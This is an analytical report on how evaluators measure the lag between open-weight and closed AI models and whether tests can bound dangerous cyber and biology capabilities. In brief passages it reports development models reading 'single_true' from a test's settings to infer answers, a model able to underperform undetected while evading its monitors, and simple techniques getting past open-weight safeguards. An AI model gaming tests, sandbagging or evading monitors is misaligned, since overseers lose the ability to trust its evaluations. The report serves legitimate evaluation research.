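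V4 beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks, and trailed it by one point on GPQA Diamond. Most of V4's deficit comes from the hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 results. The weighting makes these results count for more. For example, ARC-AGI-2 has as much weight as the three mathematics benchmarks together because it is the only abstract reasoning test in the table.

CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, harness and token budget. It also notes that it ran V4 on only some of the hacking tasks and estimated its results on the rest with the same statistical model that produces the capability estimate. The 32% is therefore partly a prediction by that model, which makes it weaker evidence for the lag than a full run would be.

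### Would a larger budget change the lag?

CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for each hacking task, which can amount to many millions of ordinary tokens. Scores on such tasks keep rising well beyond that limit, so both V4 and GPT-5.5 could probably have scored higher with more tokens.

A larger token budget could widen the gap in points without changing the lag in months. Newer closed models tend to gain the most from large budgets, which would put GPT-5.5 further ahead. But the lag depends on which older model V4 matches, so it would shorten if V4 gained more from the extra tokens than GPT-5 did and lengthen if V4 gained less.

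AISI's results suggest that raising the token limit might not change the lag much on short tasks. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack. With 100 million tokens per run, V4 did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI regards these long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

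Comparing models at equal spending would favour the open-weight ones. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4. Someone with $85 could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4. The extra attempts might shorten the lag on tasks where an attacker can fail repeatedly without being noticed, but they would not help with a step that V4 can never complete.

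### The dispute over CAISI's tests

Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that critics on the forum Hacker News objected to CAISI's choice of held-out benchmarks, while V4's supporters posted results showing it "at frontier level" on advanced academic problems. The critics have a reasonable point about PortBench. A US government office wrote it and used it to conclude that a Chinese model trails American ones, and because the tasks are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes or for a format that suits some models better.

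CAISI's evaluation already addresses part of this. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly, and it reproduced the GPQA score, which makes it less likely that V4 was badly configured. The scores also support CAISI's case. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, scored 41% on PortBench, below V4's 44%. Dropping PortBench would not remove the lag, because V4 also trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI did not write.

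A set of tests chosen in advance can still be a poor sample of what people use models for. Reproducing a score on GPQA Diamond would not reveal a fault in how the server handles tool calls, because that test doesn't involve tools. Such a fault could lower V4's scores on the agent tasks where it did worst.

The supporters' results don't contradict CAISI's either, because V4 scored 96 or 97% on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's estimate of a two-month lag is defensible for academic problems, but CAISI's tests are closer to the work of hacking or rewriting software, and they support a longer lag there.

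### One model with several lags

Other evaluations show the same unevenness. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking against several models, including Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. Kimi scored higher than Opus on one mathematics benchmark (93.1% to 82.2%) but lower on CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark (50.5% to 66.7%). By this comparison, Kimi was more than five months behind in hacking.

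The order reversed with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which lagged less in hacking than overall. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, with different tasks and a different budget, so the four-month figure is one of the better supported ones.

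Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, which would put it no more than about two months behind. On PortBench it scored about 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and reported that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A tester who gave every model the same generic prompt would have found GLM-5.2 further behind on those tests.

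An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind the closed ones and still be much less capable. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Hacking ability jumped with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the level GLM-5.2 reached in June had been the frontier only a few months before. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag, which measures past progress, doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match that jump as quickly, and defenders need to know how long that will take.

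Later results for GLM-5.3 suggest catching up may take longer. Barry puts the model 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could about five months before their article. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their finding and Barry's can both be right, because a model may show an ability for the first time well before it matches the older model's average score.

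### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

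On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed points out that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3 could therefore be further behind than the step counts suggest.

The institutes ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. This was a fair test of capability, because K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But the scores don't show what an ordinary attacker can get, since the public versions of the closed models have those safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. If that holds outside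 Anthropic's tests, an attacker may get more help from an open-weight model that is months behind than from the leading closed model.

The institutes also ran fewer tests on K3 than on the other models, which they attribute to how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error, while their estimates for the other models cover more kinds of hacking. They did not convert the result into a lag in months. Even the comparison with GLM-5.2 is approximate, because the joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier. That difference is about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

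### How outside providers can widen the gap

Testers with private questions often run a Chinese open-weight model through an outside provider that promises not to keep their data, rather than through the developer's own service. If that provider cuts off answers or mishandles tool calls, only the open-weight model's score drops, because the closed models run on their developers' own services or those of close partners.

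Suppose a provider's faults lower a model's score from 80% to 72%. The odds of success fall from 4 to about 2.6, a loss of about 80 points on CAISI's scale. At 54 points a month, the model would appear roughly a month and a half further behind than it is.

CAISI avoids outside providers by running the weights itself. It tested a version of GLM-5.2 with weights rounded to eight bits, because Z.ai appeared to serve the same version to its customers. CAISI checked this version against two of Z.ai's published scores. AISI did not use the developers' services, and says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. Both points suggest the true lag on AISI's tasks is, if anything, a little shorter than AISI's estimate.

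### How training towards public tests can narrow it

A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without improving the model much elsewhere. Test questions may end up in the training data, or the developer may train on many similar tasks and keep the version that scores best. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that Kimi K3's uneven performance "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", meaning that Moonshot may have tuned it to the tests developers use to compare models. Clark's remark is a suspicion, not a measurement, and his company competes with Moonshot.

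Such training could affect the lag about as much as a faulty provider does. If it raised an open-weight model's score from 60% to 69%, the model's odds of success would rise by half. That is a gain of about 74 points on CAISI's scale, which would shorten the lag by nearly a month and a half. If the closed models' developers trained towards the same tests to the same extent, the effects would cancel out.

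The best evidence that they don't fully cancel is the comparison of 17 benchmarks, which found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. But training towards public tests may not explain the whole difference. Private tests more often use outside providers, and three of the private benchmarks measure a kind of reasoning at which open-weight models are weaker. Closed developers have also had access to some "private" questions, as OpenAI did to most of the original FrontierMath problems. That could have raised the closed models' scores and made the lag on private tests look too long.

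### When the clock starts and stops

Raschka measures the lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, 2026, the lag had grown to 93 days. Neither model had changed, but 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model.

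Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot announced the model on October 24 and offered it through its own service before publishing the weights. Counting to October 24 gives a third figure for the lag, 53 days. The weights' publication date matters most for misuse, because nobody could remove the model's safeguards before then, but customers who only wanted to use the model could do so from October.

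The short lag Raschka reports is also weak evidence about hacking ability, because Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, according to Maier. A long lag in cyber ability would partly reflect that choice. The figure doesn't apply to every country's open-weight models either. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

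All these dates are public release dates. Developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the best internal models than behind the released ones.

### Whether the gap is closing

Analysts also disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag on hacking was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed to 4–7 months. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

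Epoch's change is too small to count as a trend. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its index, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which were released more than eight months apart. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all models alike and matters less in comparisons, but a difference of a few index points can still change the lag by months.

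The choice of benchmarks can create a trend too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that using one fixed set for every period is a mistake, because each benchmark "is a product of a particular era". Once the leading models approach 100% on an old test, they have no room left to improve, so open-weight models seem to catch up even if the leaders are pulling away on harder work. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, GPT-5.5 already scored between 96 and 100% and V4 scored 96 or 97%, so those tests could hardly have shown a lag of any length.

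## Can a test show that a model is below a danger threshold?

A test can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because its failures may come from the harness, the budget or the model's refusals, though one genuine success is enough to show that it has the ability. A failure is stronger evidence if the tester gave the model the best conditions a real attacker could create. Developers can also leave a margin for tools and methods that don't exist yet.

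### What the thresholds decide

AI developers' safety frameworks name abilities that could lead to severe harm and set out the precautions each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of ability in each area. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and the Critical level if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

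Nobody can safely test these abilities directly, so OpenAI uses proxies, such as questions about failed laboratory experiments. Each proxy has an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the level. An internal advisory group weighs the scores alongside other evidence. A conclusion that the model is below the level therefore depends on both the score and the threshold being about right.

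A score that is too high may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. But a score that is too low may lead to the release of a dangerous model without safeguards, and most faults in test conditions lower the score.

### Ranking two models and bounding one

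A harness that lowers every model's score equally does not change the ranking, but it can make a dangerous model appear safe. Suppose the danger threshold is 70% on a hacking test, and a shared harness lowers every score by 20 points. Model A scores 60% and model B scores 50%, so both appear to be below the threshold. In a better harness, A would score 80% and B 70%, so both would reach it.

To find an upper limit on what a model could do, a tester needs to run it in the conditions in which it performs best, out of all those a real user could create, even if these conditions differ between models and make a ranking less fair.

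The number of attempts matters too, especially when successes are rare. Suppose a model completes an attack on 3% of attempts. A tester who tries 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing only failures (0.97²⁰). An attacker who can try 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What rules and frameworks ask of testers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for which the EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold. Developers who sign it accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what the code's Appendix 3.2 requires of elicitation. Testers must minimise the risk of underestimating a model,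 and must match their methods to what potential misusers can do and how people are expected to use the model. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its computation allowance, harness, tools and prompts.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. The code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from August 2, 2026.

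OpenAI's framework is more specific. It calls for testing with the model's most capable settings, the best harness available and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning, because users will be able to fine-tune the model too. The framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise it.

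Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still lists capability thresholds but doesn't fix in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic says the field is moving too fast for that. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evaluation results and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Leaving the tests open lets testers adopt better methods as they appear, but gives outsiders fewer fixed requirements to check the company against. The policy acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

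Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "early warning" evaluations, which should alert the company before a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. The company aims to act while the model is still below that level, so it must estimate how far below the model is.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on elicitation. Astra refused many of the biology questions, so OpenAI also calculated each score as if every refusal had been a correct answer. These are the results for the High level, in percent:

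| Test | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

The adjustment changed the result on one test. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions about practical details that people usually learn only by doing the work. Astra answered 38 correctly, and the adjustment added 16:

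(38 + 16) ÷ 60 = 90%

Counting all 16 refused questions as correct is deliberately generous, since Astra might not have answered them all correctly. It would have needed to get 10 of them right to reach the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. Three of the four adjusted scores were over their thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as High in biology.

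For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer requests that the public version refuses. Neither version reached the threshold on any of the three tests for which OpenAI gives both scores, and the public version also fell short on a fourth. Removing the refusals didn't always raise the score. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the public version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the right choice for a bound. It also described the thresholds for its three new tests as preliminary and difficult to set, so its conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology could change even if the scores don't.

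One older test shows why a very low score needs checking. Astra had to pick the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, without knowing that there was only one. It scored 0.0%, below the 30% threshold and the 7.6% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero might mean that Astra is bad at this task, or that something in the test suited it badly. OpenAI retired the test, partly because some development versions of the model had found the phrase "single_true" in the test's settings and worked out that each group had one right answer, which could have made scores too high.

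OpenAI gave the model more generous conditions in its hacking tests. It pooled the results of five attempts per task on one benchmark and took the best of four on another. In the most demanding tests, Astra ran in Codex at the highest effort setting, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, so it would have failed under a 24-hour limit. It then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

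OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, a level that requires attacks on hardened systems. Tests by the security firm Irregular, taken alone, would have suggested that the model was below that level. Without access to the public internet, Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These failures don't cancel the model's successes in OpenAI's own tests. Astra had more tools and time in OpenAI's tests, but that may not explain the different results, because the targets were different too.

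Other developers report some of the same methods. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers mentions flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI still calls its own results a lower bound, because longer runs, more fine-tuning or a different harness could reveal more. A model may also underperform on purpose, and Astra could do so undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

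### One workday per model

When METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it spent about one workday eliciting each model's abilities. METR says this was less than it had spent on some earlier models.

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about level with the leading models of late 2024. It estimated the time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) at 31 minutes for the newest DeepSeek model, R1-0528, 29 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, and 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. METR's data file labels the o1 result "o1_elicited", which suggests that o1 had received extra work.

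Unequal effort could easily account for the gap between R1-0528 and o1, since a 26% longer time horizon would have closed it. It is less likely to explain the gap between R1-0528 and OpenAI's o3, whose 92-minute time horizon was about three times as long. METR's broad ranking is therefore fairly reliable, except for the order of models with similar time horizons.

The result is much weaker evidence of an upper limit on what the DeepSeek models can do. METR acknowledges that the models might perform much better with other harnesses. It also accessed them through OpenRouter, whereas anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them. A government that wanted to know whether R1-0528 was below a danger threshold would need a longer investigation, even if it didn't care how the model compared with o1.

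### How uncertain is a time horizon?

Even a careful test may be too imprecise to show that a model is below a threshold. In January 2026, METR published a note about how people misread its time-horizon measure. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Suppose a safety framework required action at a time horizon of 8 hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.5 is well below that, but the top of the interval is above 16 hours. To show that the model was below the threshold, METR would need the whole interval to be below 8 hours. The interval also covers only the uncertainty from METR's data under the conditions it used, and a better harness could raise the whole estimate.

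The interval is wide largely because METR has too few long tasks. The original paper used about 170 tasks, and the best models now complete most of the short ones. According to the note, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The same data can therefore be precise enough to rank models but not to set a bound on what one model can do.

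Two of the other caveats matter for thresholds:

- METR mostly measures software and research tasks. Time horizons in mathematics are similar, but those for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A threshold based on software tasks could be badly wrong for another kind of work.
- A success rate of 50% is an arbitrary place to measure. The note points out that some jobs need a rate above 98% before anyone can sensibly hand them to an AI. An attacker who can retry without being noticed may need far less than 50%, and METR's curve is not flexible enough to fit its high and low ends separately.

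The note reaffirms METR's estimate of the long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled every six to seven months. An error of a factor of two for one model has little effect on a trend that spans several orders of magnitude, but it can change whether that model is judged to be above or below a threshold.

### The case for a safety margin

If later improvements can raise a score by a known amount, a developer should act before the score reaches the danger level:

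action threshold = danger level − expected gain

Suppose the danger level on a hacking test is 70%. The developer expects from past experience that larger budgets will add 8 points and better harnesses another 7, so it sets the action threshold at 55%. A model that scores 60% is below the danger level, but the developer should already have safeguards in place, because the model could reach 75% without further training.

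The weak point of this method is that the actual gain can exceed the expected one. In the example, a model that scored 54% would need no safeguards, but a gain of 36 points, like the one Claude Opus 4.5 got from a new harness on CORE-Bench, would take it to 90%. A developer could use the largest gain seen so far instead of a typical one, but that would lower the action threshold to 34% and require safeguards for many harmless models, and the next gain could still be larger.

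A margin in percentage points also doesn't transfer well from one test to another. Suppose a new harness triples a model's odds of success. That raises a score of 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points, but raises a score of 10% to only 25%, a gain of 15. A margin expressed as a multiple of the odds would work for both scores, provided the harness has a similar effect on easy and hard tasks.

An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal at the time (Anthropic, 2026). The May 2025 version of the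 policy required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which avoids false precision but leaves the company to judge how far is enough.

Regular retesting reduces the margin that a closed model needs below the danger threshold. If its scores rise by about 2 points a month as tools improve, and the developer retests every six months, the margin has to cover about 12 points. After each retest, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so its margin has to cover every improvement that users will ever make. A developer could therefore reasonably decide that a score is low enough to release a model as a closed product but too high to publish its weights.

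A developer can also act as soon as tests can no longer rule out the danger, without putting a number on the margin. OpenAI did this with Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said preliminary results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By September 1 it had concluded that the model was Critical, so acting early had added more than three weeks of protection.

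This rule avoids predicting future gains, but it needs some standard for how much doubt is enough. Without one, a developer could rule out the danger for almost any model, or for none. The judgement is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out this level of capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might carry out sabotage. As tests become less able to show that a model can't do something, the case for releasing it has to depend more on safeguards and on evidence about how the model behaves.

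### Do generous tests exaggerate the danger?

Few attackers could run 64 helper agents for 41 hours, and the public version of Astra would refuse many of their requests. OpenAI notes that its published benchmark results for Astra reflect special access for security work, not the default product. Critics of unlimited budgets can fairly argue that such tests measure what a wealthy and patient organisation could do, and that rules based on them would burden models that pose little risk with ordinary users. The EU code ties elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers, so it doesn't demand unlimited budgets.

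Testers can answer much of this by reporting the cost beside the score. If failed attempts have no other consequences, the average cost of one success is:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

In an invented example, a tester tries three budgets:

| Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1% | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | 20% | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | 50% | $20,000 |

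The highest score, 50%, would alarm a reader who saw only that. The full table shows that someone with $1,000 has a one-in-five chance, and that the medium budget is the cheapest way to succeed, at an average of $5,000 per success. If tokens become ten times cheaper, that will fall to $500, which many more people can afford. A test that stopped at $100 per attempt would have reported 1% and missed the risk at larger budgets.

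A cost estimate doesn't account for the attacker's skill, which may be scarcer than money. Testers can measure the skill required separately by recording how much help the model received. In OpenAI's browser test, the experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and the model did the research itself. Its success therefore depended much more on computation and access to the model than on the operator's expertise. Safeguards limit access to closed models, and developers can test how well they work. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so the relevant score for those models is the one measured without safeguards.
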